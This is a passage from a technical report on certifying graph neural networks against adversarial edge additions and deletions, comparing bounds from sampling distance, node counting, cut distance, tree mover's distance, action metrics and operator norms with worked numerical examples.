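To prove it, let $M$ be the set of endpoints of the new edges, which has at most $2\delta n$ nodes. We run the sampler on both graphs with the same random choices. Until the sampler reaches a node in $M$, every node it has collected has the same neighbours in $G$ and $G'$, so it draws the same nodes and finds the same edges among them in both graphs. The two samples can therefore differ only if the sample from $G$ contains a node of $M$.

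A level-$r$ sample has at most $N_r = r(1 + r + \dots + r^r)$ nodes. Each endpoint of a new edge is a uniformly random node, chosen independently of the sample, so it falls into the sample with probability at most $N_r/n$. There are $2\delta n$ endpoints, so the samples differ with probability at most $2\delta N_r$. The total variation distance is at most this probability, and it never exceeds 1. Averaged over the random edges, the sampling distance therefore satisfies

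$$\mathbb{E}\,[d(G,G')] \le \sum_{r=1}^{\infty} 2^{-r} \min(1,\, 2\delta N_r).$$

The numbers $N_r$ grow very fast (2, 14, 120, 1,364, 19,530), so for small $\delta$ the first few terms are tiny and all later ones are at the cap. The terms up to a cutoff $s$ add up to at most $4\delta s^{s+1}$, and the later terms add up to at most $2^{-s}$. Setting $s$ to about $\log_2 \log_2 (1/\delta)$ makes the second bound roughly $1/\log_2(1/\delta)$ and the first much smaller, which proves the proposition.

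The published proof has two minor errors, neither of which changes the order of the bound. It counts only $r^r$ nodes per sample, and one line gives the probability of missing $M$ instead of the probability of hitting it. The figures below are recalculated with the full node count and do not appear in the paper.

| New edges per node, $\delta$ | From levels below the cap | From levels at the cap | Bound on the average distance | $1/\log_2(1/\delta)$ |
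|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.039 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.100 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.0013 | 0.0039 | 0.0052 | 0.033 |

With the paper's node count, the first bound would have been 0.10 instead of 0.16.

The proof cuts off the sum earlier than necessary, so the bound can be made to fall faster than the stated rate. A cutoff near $\log(1/\delta)/(2\log\log(1/\delta))$ gives a bound that shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/\log(1/\delta)$. Even then, a thousandfold cut in the number of edges lowers the bound only five- or sixfold.

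These bounds hold in expectation over the random edges, so a particular draw can exceed them. By Markov's inequality, at most one draw in ten moves the graph by more than ten times the bound. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the expected distance is at most 0.028, so the distance stays below 0.28 in at least 90% of draws.

When we know which level an estimator uses, bounding the change at that level directly is better than going through the sampling distance. For the 5-profile estimator with tolerance 0.1, the bound above requires fewer than about one new edge per 14 billion nodes to keep the average distance below 0.003. But the estimator uses only level 5, so it is enough that $2\delta \cdot 19{,}530 \le 0.1$, which allows one new edge per 390,000 nodes. The limit from the sampling distance is stricter because the distance also includes differences at higher levels, which don't affect this estimator.

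Proposition 9 covers only additions. Its proof fails for deletions because a randomly chosen existing edge is more likely to end at a hub than at an ordinary node. For deletions, suppose each edge disappears independently with probability $q$. One can couple the two samples so that they agree unless an edge inside the sample from $G$ has disappeared. A sample with $N_r$ nodes contains at most $N_r(N_r-1)/2$ edges, so the average total variation distance is at most $q$ times that number: $q$ at level 1, $91q$ at level 2 and $7{,}140q$ at level 3. Unlike $\delta$, which is a number of edges per node, $q$ is a share of the existing edges.

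### One chosen edge between two hubs

The proof for random additions relies on every node being equally likely to receive a new edge. Maehara and NT point out that an attacker can move a graph more easily, especially one with a hub. If $M$ contains a node with a large PageRank, the sample is likely to include that node, and the bound no longer holds. They give no example, so the following one is an original calculation.

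Suppose we add an edge between the hubs of two separate stars, each with $m$ leaves. Every random ball contains the hub of its root's star, since the root is either the hub or a leaf whose only neighbour is the hub. The $r$ roots of a level-$r$ sample all fall in the same star with probability $2^{1-r}$.

Before the edit, the sampled graph is connected only if all the roots are in one star. After the edit it is always connected, because a sample includes every edge among its nodes, and that includes the edge between the hubs. The event "the sample is connected" thus has probability $2^{1-r}$ in one graph and 1 in the other, so the total variation distance at level $r$ is at least $1 - 2^{1-r}$. Adding up the levels gives

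$$d(G,G') \ge \sum_{r\ge1} 2^{-r}\left(1-2^{1-r}\right) = 1 - \tfrac23 = \tfrac13 .$$

This holds for every $m$. As $m$ grows, the $r$-th total variation term tends to $1-2^{1-r}$ and the distance to 1/3, because samples whose roots all lie in the same star differ only if the sampler steps from one hub to the other.

When each star has a million leaves, adding one particular edge moves the graph of two million nodes by a third of the maximum sampling distance. The chance that 1,000 edges added at random would include that edge is about one in two billion.

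PageRank describes how often a random walker visits a node if the walker sometimes jumps to a random node instead of following an edge. In the form given in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021), the score of node $i$ satisfies

$$PR(i) = \frac{1-\alpha}{n} + \alpha \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{PR(j)}{d_j}, \qquad \alpha = 0.85.$$

For two large stars, this gives each hub about 23% of the total score, however many leaves there are.

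Unlike the PageRank walker, the sampler takes at most $r$ steps from a root and never restarts. It is closer to the score in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which starts a fixed-length walk at every node and sums the probabilities that it ends at the node being scored. For one-step walks, each hub collects almost half of the total. The paper uses this score to choose which nodes to attack when the attacker has no access to the model's parameters or predictions. An attacker needs only the graph to find the nodes for which Proposition 9 offers no protection.

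A large move in sampling distance can change an estimable output. One example is the probability that, if we draw two random nodes and one random neighbour of each, those two neighbours are adjacent. An algorithm can estimate this probability with a fixed number of queries, so it is uniformly continuous. In the two-star graph, it is close to 0 before the edit and close to 1/2 afterwards, because two random leaves belong to different stars half the time and their neighbours are then the two joined hubs. A classifier that thresholds this probability at 1/4 would change its answer after one edit.

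However, this edge would barely change the output of many networks. If each layer takes the mean over neighbours, the new edge contributes one of the $m+1$ terms in each hub's average. *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2021) shows that filters built on the normalised Laplacian are stable when the edited edges join nodes of high degree and are not concentrated around any one node. The entries of this matrix weight edges by the degrees at both ends, much as a GCN does. With 10,000 leaves per star, the paper's bound on the change in the matrix is about 0.005.

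Conversely, an edge between two nodes of low degree can have a large effect by the measure of Kenlay and colleagues but a small one in sampling distance. In a large graph made up of separate linked pairs, their formula gives 0.79 for joining two pairs, while the sampling distance tends to 0 as the number of pairs grows. The results differ because their measure allows for an input concentrated on the affected nodes, whereas the sampling distance depends on how often a random sample reveals the edit.

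### Chosen edges when degrees are bounded

Suppose that no node in the original graph has more than $D$ neighbours. The number of nodes within $t$ steps of a given node, including the node itself, is then at most

$$B_D(t) = 1 + D + D(D-1) + \dots + D(D-1)^{t-1}.$$

The edges changed by $k$ edits have at most $2k$ endpoints. A random ball of radius $r$ contains one of these endpoints only if its root is within $r$ steps of it, which is true of at most $2k\,B_D(r)$ nodes. With $r$ roots per sample, the total variation distance at level $r$ is therefore at most $2kr\,B_D(r)/n$, whichever edges the attacker picks. For $D = 4$, a single edit moves a graph by at most 0.061 in sampling distance if it has 10,000 nodes, and by at most 0.0052 if it has a million.

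Researchers in property testing, who study how to check a graph's properties from small samples, have used this counting step before. Fichtenberger, Peng and Sohler (2018), in *Every Testable (Infinite) Property of Bounded-Degree Graphs Contains an Infinite Hyperfinite Subproperty*, proved that in graphs with maximum degree $d$, changing an edge alters the radius-$k$ view from at most $3d^k$ nodes. A few edits can therefore change how common each local view is only slightly. However, graphs with similar frequencies of local views can still be many edits apart, as the expander example showed.

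Fichtenberger, Gentle and colleagues (2026) use a similar bound of at most $2d^k+1$ altered views per edit to protect privacy in *Private Graph Property Testing*. Privacy here means that an algorithm's output distribution hardly depends on any single edge, so it also concerns two nearly identical distributions of samples. Certificates from random edge noise, covered in their own section, compare distributions of random samples too.

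### A certificate from counting nodes

The same count also gives a certificate that doesn't use the sampling distance. The certificate and the numbers below are original to this report. Suppose a message-passing network with $L$ layers outputs a number $y_v$ between 0 and 1 for each node $v$. The mean readout is $F(G) = \frac1n \sum_v y_v$, and the predicted class depends on whether $F(G)$ is above or below a threshold.

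Let $T$ be the set of endpoints of the edited edges. A node outside $T$ has the same neighbours before and after the attack. If the layers use plain neighbour sums, the attack can therefore change the first layer's output only at nodes in $T$. Each further layer can spread the change by one more step, so after $L$ layers the outputs can differ only at nodes within $L-1$ steps of $T$.

An attacker may try to extend this reach by adding edges, but that does not work. Every edited edge has both ends in $T$, so a path from any other node must arrive at $T$ before it can use one. The nodes within a given number of steps of $T$ are therefore the same in both graphs, and the degree bound has to hold only for the original graph. At most $2k\,B_D(L-1)$ outputs can change, each by at most 1, so

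$$|F(G) - F(G')| \le \frac{2k\,B_D(L-1)}{n}.$$

Suppose a graph has $n = 10{,}000$, $D = 4$ and $L = 2$, and $F(G)$ is 0.2 from the threshold. An endpoint and its neighbours are at most 5 nodes, so each edit changes at most 10 outputs. $F(G)$ can cross the threshold only if the outputs change by a total of at least $0.2 \cdot 10{,}000 = 2{,}000$. Fewer than 200 edits therefore cannot change the prediction.

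The guarantee is weaker for a GCN, because an edit at node $u$ also changes the weights of the other edges at $u$, and so the messages that $u$'s neighbours receive. Kenlay and colleagues give an exact formula for the change in the normalised Laplacian, with a separate term for these surviving edges. The edit now changes the first layer's output at the endpoints and all their neighbours, and the second layer spreads the change one step further. Up to $B_4(2) = 17$ nodes lie within two steps of an endpoint, so each edit changes at most 34 outputs, and the prediction is safe up to 58 edits.

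Layers that take a plain mean over neighbours can be grouped with layers that sum over them. Each node divides only by its own degree, so an edit at $u$ does not change the weights that $u$'s neighbours use.

The certified number drops quickly as networks get deeper or degrees get larger. The graph in this table again has 10,000 nodes and a distance of 0.2 to the threshold:

| Maximum degree | Layers | Outputs changed per edit, sum or mean | Edits certified | Outputs changed per edit, GCN | Edits certified |
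|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 199 | 34 | 58 |
| 4 | 3 | 34 | 58 | 106 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 106 | 18 | 322 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 22 | 90 | 202 | 9 |
| 50 | 2 | 102 | 19 | 5,002 | 0 |

If the attacker also cannot give any node more than $D$ neighbours, the counts improve a little, because the two endpoints of an edit are adjacent either before or after it and so their neighbourhoods overlap. For $D = 4$ and two layers, each edit then changes at most 8 outputs under a sum, which certifies 249 edits, and at most 26 in a GCN, which certifies 76.

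The maximum degree is a crude summary of a graph with only a few hubs. An analyst can instead count, for every node, how many nodes lie within $L-1$ steps of it, or within $L$ steps for a GCN, and add up the $2k$ largest counts. Suppose one node has 1,000 neighbours and all the others have at most 4. For two layers with neighbour sums, the hub's count is 1,001 and the others' counts are at most 5. With 100 edits the total is at most $1{,}001 + 199 \cdot 5 = 1{,}996$, which is below the threshold of 2,000, so 100 edits are certified, whereas the maximum degree alone would certify none.

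Some common design choices invalidate the count:

- **Degree as a feature.** If the input features include each node's degree, an edit changes the endpoints' vectors before the first layer. Sum and mean layers then need the larger GCN count.
- **Global information.** A layer that rescales vectors by an average over the whole graph, or an extra node linked to all others, lets every edit affect every output.
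- **Another readout.** With a sum, a larger graph brings no extra protection. With a maximum, one changed node can decide the result. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling*, found a similar pattern in bounds for attacks on a GCN's node features. Averaging divides the bound for a sum by $n$, while the bound for a maximum depends on the single node with the most influence.

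Even when it applies, the certificate is pessimistic, because it is calculated as if every output an edit can reach moves all the way from 0 to 1 or back. The network's weights affect it only through the distance to the threshold. On small graphs, it cannot guarantee the result against even one edit. For a molecule of 25 atoms with the same distance of 0.2 to the threshold, the outputs need to change by a total of only 5, and one edit can reach 10 of them.

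It also protects only the average, so the prediction for a node next to an edited edge may well change. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) uses the limited reach of message passing to certify many node predictions at once, but its method requires knowing which nodes an edit can affect. With two layers and unrestricted additions, an attacker can bring any node within reach of any other, so this advantage disappears for added edges. A mean readout avoids the problem because only the number of affected nodes matters.

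### Limiting degrees before the network runs

For graphs with many hubs, one option is to remove edges until no node has more than $D$ edges. Fichtenberger and colleagues describe this as a standard technique in private graph analysis. It doesn't suit their own algorithms, which must avoid reading the whole graph, but an ordinary graph neural network reads the whole graph anyway.

The trimming rule must be stable. Suppose every node lists its first $D$ neighbours in a fixed order that doesn't depend on the graph, and an edge survives only if each endpoint lists the other. Adding an edge between $u$ and $v$ can push one neighbour off each of their lists, and deleting one can let one neighbour back onto each. Either way, the edit changes at most three edges of the trimmed graph, which have at most four endpoints in total.

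Each edit therefore counts for four endpoints instead of two. In the example with 10,000 nodes, $D = 4$ and two layers, this certifies 99 edits for sum or mean layers and 29 for a GCN, however large the hubs were originally. However, removing edges discards information. In the two-star graph, each hub would keep four leaves and all the other leaves would become isolated, so a model that needs the hubs to make good predictions could become robust but much less accurate.

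### What "linearly many" edges means in practice

Maehara and NT conclude from Proposition 9 that to change their network's output "one needs to add linearly many random edges", which they call impractical in extremely large graphs. "Linearly many" means a fixed number per node, which can be very small. At one edge per 390,000 nodes, the rate found above for the 5-profile estimator, the guarantee for a graph of 10 million nodes covers only 25 random edges. The proposition doesn't show that more edges would change the output, since it only gives an upper bound on the distance.

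A linear number of wrong edges can also be realistic, because errors in data often occur at a roughly constant rate. *AdvSynGNN* (2026) reports tests on OGBN-Proteins, a network of proteins with several hundred links per node on average. Adding 5% more edges at random lowered a GCN's ROC-AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, by 4.83% relative to the clean graph. Deleting 5% of the edges lowered it by 3.21%, and deleting 10% lowered it by 6.74%. Adding 5% means more than ten new edges per node, while Proposition 9 requires fewer than one, so the proposition is informative about a few wrong edges in a very large graph but not about error rates like these.

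Averages can be useful for other purposes, as long as it is clear what they average over. In *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that worst-case analysis can be too pessimistic. They calculate the expected change in a network's node vectors over random node features, with the edge change held fixed. They then use the result to search for the most damaging edges, and the resulting attack causes larger average changes than the existing methods they compare it with. A small average over random edges would not protect a network against such a search.

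When degrees are bounded, the number of edge changes guaranteed to be safe grows linearly with the number of nodes, even if an attacker chooses the edges. The counting certificate gives the constant, and in the example with neighbour sums it covers changes to just under 2% as many edges as there are nodes. The guarantee is weakest for networks such as social platforms, where a few accounts have millions of neighbours. An attacker can then choose edges at the nodes that most samples contain, and the counting certificate may cover no changes unless the model first limits the degrees.

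## From a Lipschitz constant to a number of edges in other graph distances

Message-passing networks are continuous in several graph distances, including the sampling distance. The others suit different ways of aggregating neighbours, and some are easier to calculate. The same method gives a certificate for each distance.

### The margin-over-Lipschitz recipe

The continuity argument from the first section is easiest to apply to the margin. If the margin $m(G)$ of the originally predicted class has Lipschitz constant $L$ in some distance $d$, the prediction stays the same for every changed graph $G'$ with $L\,d(G,G') < m(G)$. If $D(k)$ is the largest distance that $k$ allowed edits can move $G$, then the certified radius, as a number of edges, is the largest $k$ with $L\,D(k) < m(G)$.

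Running the network once gives the margin. The other two quantities need proven upper bounds. An estimate of $L$ from sampled pairs of graphs can only err by being too low, which makes the certified radius too large.

Most published theorems give a Lipschitz constant for the scores, from which the reader must derive one for the margin. If every score has constant $L_s$, the margin's constant is at most $2L_s$, as before. If $L_s$ instead bounds the change in the whole score vector, measured in the Euclidean norm, the margin's constant is at most $\sqrt2\,L_s$.

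Multiplying a bound $\varepsilon$ on the distance caused by one edit by $k$ gives a valid $D(k)$ only if $\varepsilon$ also holds for edits to the intermediate graphs. In some distances, an edit moves the graph farther when earlier edits have added neighbours at the same node.

Dividing a distance by 1,000 multiplies the Lipschitz constant $L$ by 1,000 without changing the network, so only the product $L\,D(k)$ can be compared between distances.

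### Cut distance, for dense graphs

The cut distance compares how many edges run between large groups of nodes. For two graphs on the same $n$ nodes, with adjacency matrices $A$ and $A'$, take any two sets of nodes $S$ and $T$, count the edges between them in each graph, and look for the sets where the counts differ most:

$$d_\square(G,G') = \max_{S,T}\ \frac{1}{n^2}\left|\sum_{u\in S}\sum_{v\in T} (A_{uv}-A'_{uv})\right| .$$

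The cut distance $\delta_\square$ is the smallest value that relabelling the nodes can achieve. To compare graphs of different sizes, one spreads each graph's nodes evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and replaces the sums with integrals. *A graphon-signal analysis of graph neural networks* (Levie, 2023) adds a term for differences in node features. Edge edits leave that term at zero unless the features encode degrees.

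The cut distance is small when edge additions and deletions cancel within every large group. For example, two graphs with 1,000 nodes, each made by tossing a fair coin for every pair of nodes, differ on about 250,000 pairs, but their cut distance is typically below 0.05.

The networks in Levie's theory use a normalised sum, which divides the sum over neighbours by the number of nodes in the whole graph:

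$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = \mu\Big(h_v^{(\ell)},\ \frac1n \sum_{u} A_{vu}\,\Phi\big(h_v^{(\ell)},h_u^{(\ell)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ computes a message and $\mu$ updates the node. Levie proved that the node vectors are Lipschitz continuous in the cut norm if $\Phi$ is built from Lipschitz functions, $\mu$ is Lipschitz, and the features are bounded. The Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with the number of layers.

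That theorem concerns node vectors averaged over sets of nodes, and it does not bound the change in any single node's vector. An attacker can change all 999 pairs at one node of a 1,000-node graph while moving the graph a distance of only 0.002, and that node's vector may then be completely different.

Rauchwerger and Levie (2026), in *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks with a mean readout and features of any dimension. If all the functions involved have bounded Lipschitz constants and bounded values at zero, then

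$$\max_c |z_c(G)-z_c(G')| \le L_s\, \delta_\square(G,G') .$$

The cost of $k$ edits is easy to find. Each edit changes two entries of the adjacency matrix by 1, so no choice of $S$ and $T$ can register a difference above $2k$, and

$$\delta_\square(G,G') \le \frac{2k}{n^2}.$$

For $k$ additions this is exact, because relabelling cannot hide the change in the total number of edges.

For $n = 1{,}000$, a margin of 0.1 and a margin constant of $L = 10$, the condition $10 \cdot 2k/10^6 < 0.1$ gives $k < 5{,}000$, so the certificate covers up to 4,999 edits. If the graph has 3,000 edges, an attacker could delete all of them and add 1,999 others anywhere without changing the prediction.

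The guarantee is true but vacuous, because a network whose answer stays the same when all edges are deleted has based that answer on the node features, and a model without a graph could match it. This happens because the aggregation divides by 1,000, which, with an average of six neighbours per node, shrinks a typical message to 0.6% of a neighbour's vector. Amran, Gilat and Levie (2026), in *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs*, note that such a network gives roughly the same output on all sparse graphs. In this example, the certificate covers the deletion of every edge once the graph has more than 600 nodes.

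*Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* describes the normalised sum as comparable in practice to the ordinary sum. This is compatible with the calculation, because training can offset the division with larger weights, but these raise $L$. If one layer multiplies its messages by 1,000 to undo the division, $L$ can rise from 10 to 10,000, and the number of certified edits then falls from 4,999 to 4.

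On dense graphs, the same calculation is informative. If half of all pairs of nodes are joined, a graph with 1,000 nodes has about 250,000 edges, and 4,999 edits equal about 2% of that number.

### Tree mover's distance, for sums over neighbours

*Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) starts from the computation tree that a message-passing network uses at each node. The tree for a node $v$ has $v$ at the root, its neighbours on the second level, their neighbours on the third, and so on. The node $v$ reappears on the third level because it is a neighbour of its own neighbours. A network with $T$ layers uses trees with $T+1$ levels.

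The distance between two trees is the distance between the root features plus a weighted cost of matching the subtrees below the roots:

$$\mathrm{TD}(T_a,T_b) = \|x_a - x_b\| + w \cdot \mathrm{OT}(\text{subtrees of } a,\ \text{subtrees of } b).$$

OT stands for optimal transport, which here means the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance, where the distance between two matched subtrees is again a tree distance. If one root has fewer subtrees, blank trees (a single node with feature zero) fill the gaps. The tree mover's distance (TMD) between two graphs is the smallest total tree distance over matchings between all the trees of one graph and all the trees of the other. This total is not divided by the number of nodes.

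Chuang and Jegelka proved their main theorem for GIN with a sum readout and a single output whose sign gives the class. If the functions applied in the $T$ layers and after the readout have Lipschitz constants $K_1,\dots,K_{T+1}$, then

$$|h(G)-h(G')| \le K_1 K_2\cdots K_{T+1}\cdot \mathrm{TMD}(G,G').$$

The weights $w$ depend on the level and come from Pascal's triangle. For two layers, a root counts once, its neighbours twice and the third level once, because $(I+A)^2 = I + 2A + A^2$.

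For edits, Chuang and Jegelka bound the effect of deleting one edge by the size of the computation trees at its two ends. If $T=2$ and every feature vector has length 1, their bound works out to

$$\mathrm{TMD}(G,G') \le 4 + 2(d_u + d_v),$$

where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the degrees before the deletion. Two endpoints with four neighbours each give 20. This is close to the worst case. A network that only adds, with all its functions equal to the identity and every feature equal to 1, changes its output by 18.

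The same formula applies to an addition, using the degrees after the edit. Joining two nodes of degree 4 therefore moves the graph a distance of up to 24, and ten such additions between separate pairs move it up to 240. If the attacker attaches all ten edges to the same node, each edge raises that node's degree for the next, and the total bound rises to 330. Multiplying the bound for the first edit by ten would then understate the total and give a false certificate.

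Suppose the readout takes the mean, which divides the bound by $n$. In a graph with 10,000 nodes of degree at most 4, a deletion moves the output by at most 0.002 times the product of the Lipschitz constants. If the output is 0.2 from the threshold and the product is 1, the prediction is guaranteed not to change under 99 deletions, or 999 if the product is 0.1. The counting certificate gave 199 edits for a two-layer sum network with any weights on such a graph, so the tree distance is worth the extra work when the weights are small.

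A sum readout involves no division, so the same network's output must exceed 20 to certify a single deletion, or 160 if each of its three functions has a Lipschitz constant of 2.

It is less clear how far these bounds lie above real output changes. Chuang and Jegelka trained GINs on MUTAG, a collection of small molecules, changed the graphs at random, and plotted the change in output against a bound based on TMD. They describe the bound as reasonably tight, but it uses the largest ratio of output change to distance in a sample of graph pairs instead of the theorem's product of Lipschitz constants. Another pair might exceed that ratio. The experiment supports TMD as a good description of which changes matter to a network, but it does not measure how loose the theorem's certificate is.

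Computing the exact distance for one pair took 0.34 seconds on average for molecules with 30 nodes and 32 seconds for graphs with 284 nodes. That is fast enough to check one suspicious change, but an attacker could make far too many different changes for all of them to be checked, so a certificate has to use the edge-deletion bound.

### Measures in place of trees

In TMD, two graphs of very different sizes are always far apart, even if their local structure is the same. *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* replaces the list of subtrees below each node with a measure in which every neighbour has mass $1/n$. If two nodes have different numbers of neighbours, the resulting distance adds the difference in total mass to the transport cost. This distance is called the DIDM mover's distance, after "distributions of iterated degree measures".

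Networks with normalised sums and a mean readout are Lipschitz continuous in this distance, with a constant that depends only on the number of layers and the Lipschitz constants of the functions. Conversely, the paper proves that if all networks with suitably bounded constants give nearly the same output on two graphs, the graphs must be close in this distance. The cut distance lacks this second property because it can separate graphs on which every message-passing network gives the same output.

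The converse matters more for theory than for counting edges. With one layer, an edit changes the neighbour mass of two nodes by $1/n$ each, and each node has weight $1/n$ in the comparison. So $k$ edits move the graph a distance of at most $2k/n^2$, the same bound as in cut distance, and the certificate is vacuous on sparse graphs for the same reason.

As a plausibility check, the paper compared 49 random graphs of 30 nodes, whose two halves were gradually better connected, with a fiftieth. It found a strong correlation between the distance and the change in output. The networks had random weights, so the result does not show how trained networks respond to edits. Computing the distance takes time proportional to about $n^5\log n$ per layer.

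Amran and colleagues removed the restriction to dense graphs. They treat a graph as an operator, a rule that turns one assignment of numbers to nodes into another by aggregating over neighbours. Their theory covers graphs of every size, provided the total weight of the edges at any node stays below a fixed bound $r$. This limits the maximum degree to $r$ when the operator uses ordinary sums, but every graph qualifies when the sums are normalised.

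The theory also covers the GCN-style weights $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, but the bound on the total weight then excludes large hubs, since the weights at the centre of a star with $m$ leaves add up to $\sqrt m$. A plain mean over neighbours does not fit the setting directly, because its matrix $D^{-1}A$ is not symmetric.

Amran and colleagues compare two operators by applying each to test functions. For an operator $A$, they take $j$ functions $v_1,\dots,v_j$ that give each node a number between $-1$ and 1, and record the joint distribution over the nodes of the values $v_i$, the aggregated values $Av_i$ and the node features. Each choice of functions gives one distribution, and the set of all these distributions is called the $j$-profile. The action metric sums the differences between two graphs' $j$-profiles over all $j$, with weights $2^{-j}$, much as the sampling distance adds up its levels.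 Networks with a mean readout are Lipschitz continuous in this metric, with a constant that depends on the number of layers, the Lipschitz constants of the network's functions and $r$.

The paper does not count edges, but the cost of an edit follows from the definition. With ordinary sums, an edit at $u$ and $v$ changes $Av_i$ only at those two nodes, by at most 1 each. If Euclidean distance measures the transport cost, the $j$-profiles differ by at most $2k\sqrt j/n$ after $k$ edits, and so

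$$d_M(G,G') \le \frac{2k}{n}\sum_{j\ge1} \frac{\sqrt j}{2^j} \approx \frac{2.7\,k}{n}.$$

Each edit now moves the graph a distance of order $1/n$ instead of $1/n^2$. With $n=1{,}000$, a margin of 0.1 and $L = 10$, the recipe gives 3 edits, compared with 4,999 for cut distance. This doesn't mean the guarantee got weaker, because the two constants belong to different networks. The smaller number applies to networks whose output depends on sparse edges.

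This result applies only if the edited graph also respects the bound $r$, so the threat model needs a local budget, or $r$ must be large enough to include the attacker's additions. The Lipschitz property also holds only in the action metric. For the coarser DIDM mover's distance on sparse graphs, Amran and colleagues prove uniform equicontinuity, meaning that for every tolerance there is a distance within which the outputs of all the networks change by no more than that tolerance. The theorem doesn't give the size of that distance, so we can't derive a number of edges from it.

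### Operator norm, for spectral networks

Work on spectral networks represents the graph by a symmetric matrix $S$, such as the adjacency matrix, and measures the change $E = S - S'$ directly. The operator norm $\|E\|$ is the largest factor by which $E$ can stretch a vector.

Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks built from graph filters. A filter multiplies the node values by a polynomial in $S$:

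$$H(S) = \sum_k h_k S^k, \qquad h(\lambda) = \sum_k h_k \lambda^k .$$

The function $h$ describes how strongly the filter amplifies the part of the input that belongs to the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The theorem requires $|h(\lambda)|\le 1$ and a constant $C$ such that

$$|h(\lambda_2)-h(\lambda_1)| \le C\,|\lambda_2-\lambda_1| .$$

If $\|E\| \le \varepsilon$ after the best relabelling of the nodes, then, up to relabelling,

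$$\|H(S)-H(S')\| \le C\,(1+\delta\sqrt n)\,\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2).$$

The number $\delta$ measures how far the eigenvectors of $E$ are from those of $S$, and it never exceeds 8. A network with $T$ layers and $F$ features per layer multiplies the leading term by $T F^{T-1}$.

This theorem is not a certificate as it stands. One edit to an unweighted adjacency matrix gives $\varepsilon = 1$, so the unspecified remainder of order $\varepsilon^2$ need not be small. The leading term can also be too large to be informative. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 8$ it is $254\,C$, whereas two filters with $|h|\le1$ differ by at most 2. Gama and colleagues call their bound for whole networks quite loose, and they intend it for graphs that are measured with error or change over time, not for attacks.

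They also give a version for relative changes, of the form $S' = S + ES + SE$. In this version, the filter can vary quickly near $\lambda = 0$ if it is nearly flat at large eigenvalues. Relative changes suit edge weights that drift in proportion to their size, but they cannot describe every edit. If two nodes have no edges at all, $ES + SE$ is zero for that pair, so no relative change can join them. The one version of the theorem whose bound does not grow with $n$ requires $E$ to be close to a multiple of the identity, which means rescaling all edge weights by almost the same factor.

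For a simple GCN-like network, a direct argument avoids the remainder. Let each layer multiply by $S = D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, whose norm is at most 1, then by a weight matrix $W_\ell$, with no bias, and apply ReLU. Writing $X$ and $X'$ for the node vectors that enter a layer before and after the edit,

$$SXW - S'X'W = (S-S')XW + S'(X-X')W .$$

So each layer passes on the earlier error and adds a term proportional to $\|E\|$. If all input vectors have length at most 1, the mean readout after $T$ layers changes by at most $T\,\|W_1\|\cdots\|W_T\|\,\|E\|$. For two layers with weight matrices of norm 1, the margin changes by at most $2\sqrt2\,\|E\| \approx 2.8\,\|E\|$.

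In the earlier examples from Kenlay and colleagues, joining two hubs with 10,000 leaves each changes $S$ by at most 0.005, so a margin of 0.1 is safe by this bound. For joining two separate linked pairs, their formula gives 0.79, and the bound on the margin's change is 2.2. The bound is still 2.2 in a graph of a million nodes, where editing four nodes hardly affects an average, because the norm allows for an input concentrated on those four. Zhang and colleagues' averages over random features are less pessimistic, but they are not worst-case guarantees.

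The norm $\|E\|$ also does not determine how many edges changed. For the unweighted adjacency matrix, if $k$ edits affect $k$ separate pairs of nodes, $E$ swaps the two values in each pair, perhaps with a change of sign, and sets the values at all other nodes to zero. It stretches no vector, so $\|E\| = 1$ for every $k$. If all $k$ edits are at one node, $\|E\| = \sqrt k$. A hundred edits can therefore have norm 1 or 10, depending on where they are.

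Some denser patterns of edits have a larger norm. Adding all ten edges among five nodes gives norm 4, compared with 3.2 for ten edits at one node. The norm of $k$ edits is at most $\sqrt{2k}$, and also at most the largest number of edits at any one node.

A guarantee for $\|E\| \le 1$ on a graph with 1,000 nodes therefore covers 500 edits if no two share a node, but it does not cover two edits at the same node, so 500 is not a certified radius. To cover every set of 50 edits, the general bound requires a tolerance of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. A local budget of $\delta$ edits per node keeps the norm at or below $\delta$ whatever the global budget is, so operator-norm guarantees best fit threat models with local budgets.

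### Networks that are discontinuous across resolutions

*Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions* (Koke, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a seemingly small change that standard networks handle badly. The paper uses QM7, a set of organic molecules, and the network has to predict each molecule's atomisation energy (the energy needed to split it into separate atoms). Every atom is a node, and edge weights are larger between closer atoms. In a coarse version of the data, each heavy atom and the hydrogen atoms around it become one node, so ethane shrinks from eight nodes to two.

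The table gives mean absolute errors in kcal/mol. ChebNet is a standard spectral network, and the last row shows one of the networks that Koke and colleagues designed to fix the problem.

| Network | Trained on full, tested on full | Trained on full, tested on coarse | Trained on coarse, tested on coarse | Trained on coarse, tested on full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 63.6 | 136.7 | 63.6 | 138.1 |
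| ChebNet | 66.7 | 447.8 | 71.5 | 158.7 |
| GIN | 17 | 658.4 | 38.3 | 1,835.4 |
| Modified spectral network | 15.9 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

The GCN's error roughly doubles when the resolution changes, and GIN's rises by a factor of almost 40 or more.

To show that this is a failure of continuity, Koke and colleagues gradually moved the hydrogen atoms towards their heavy atoms. The full graph then approaches the coarse one, but the networks' internal representations of the full graph do not approach those of the coarse graph.

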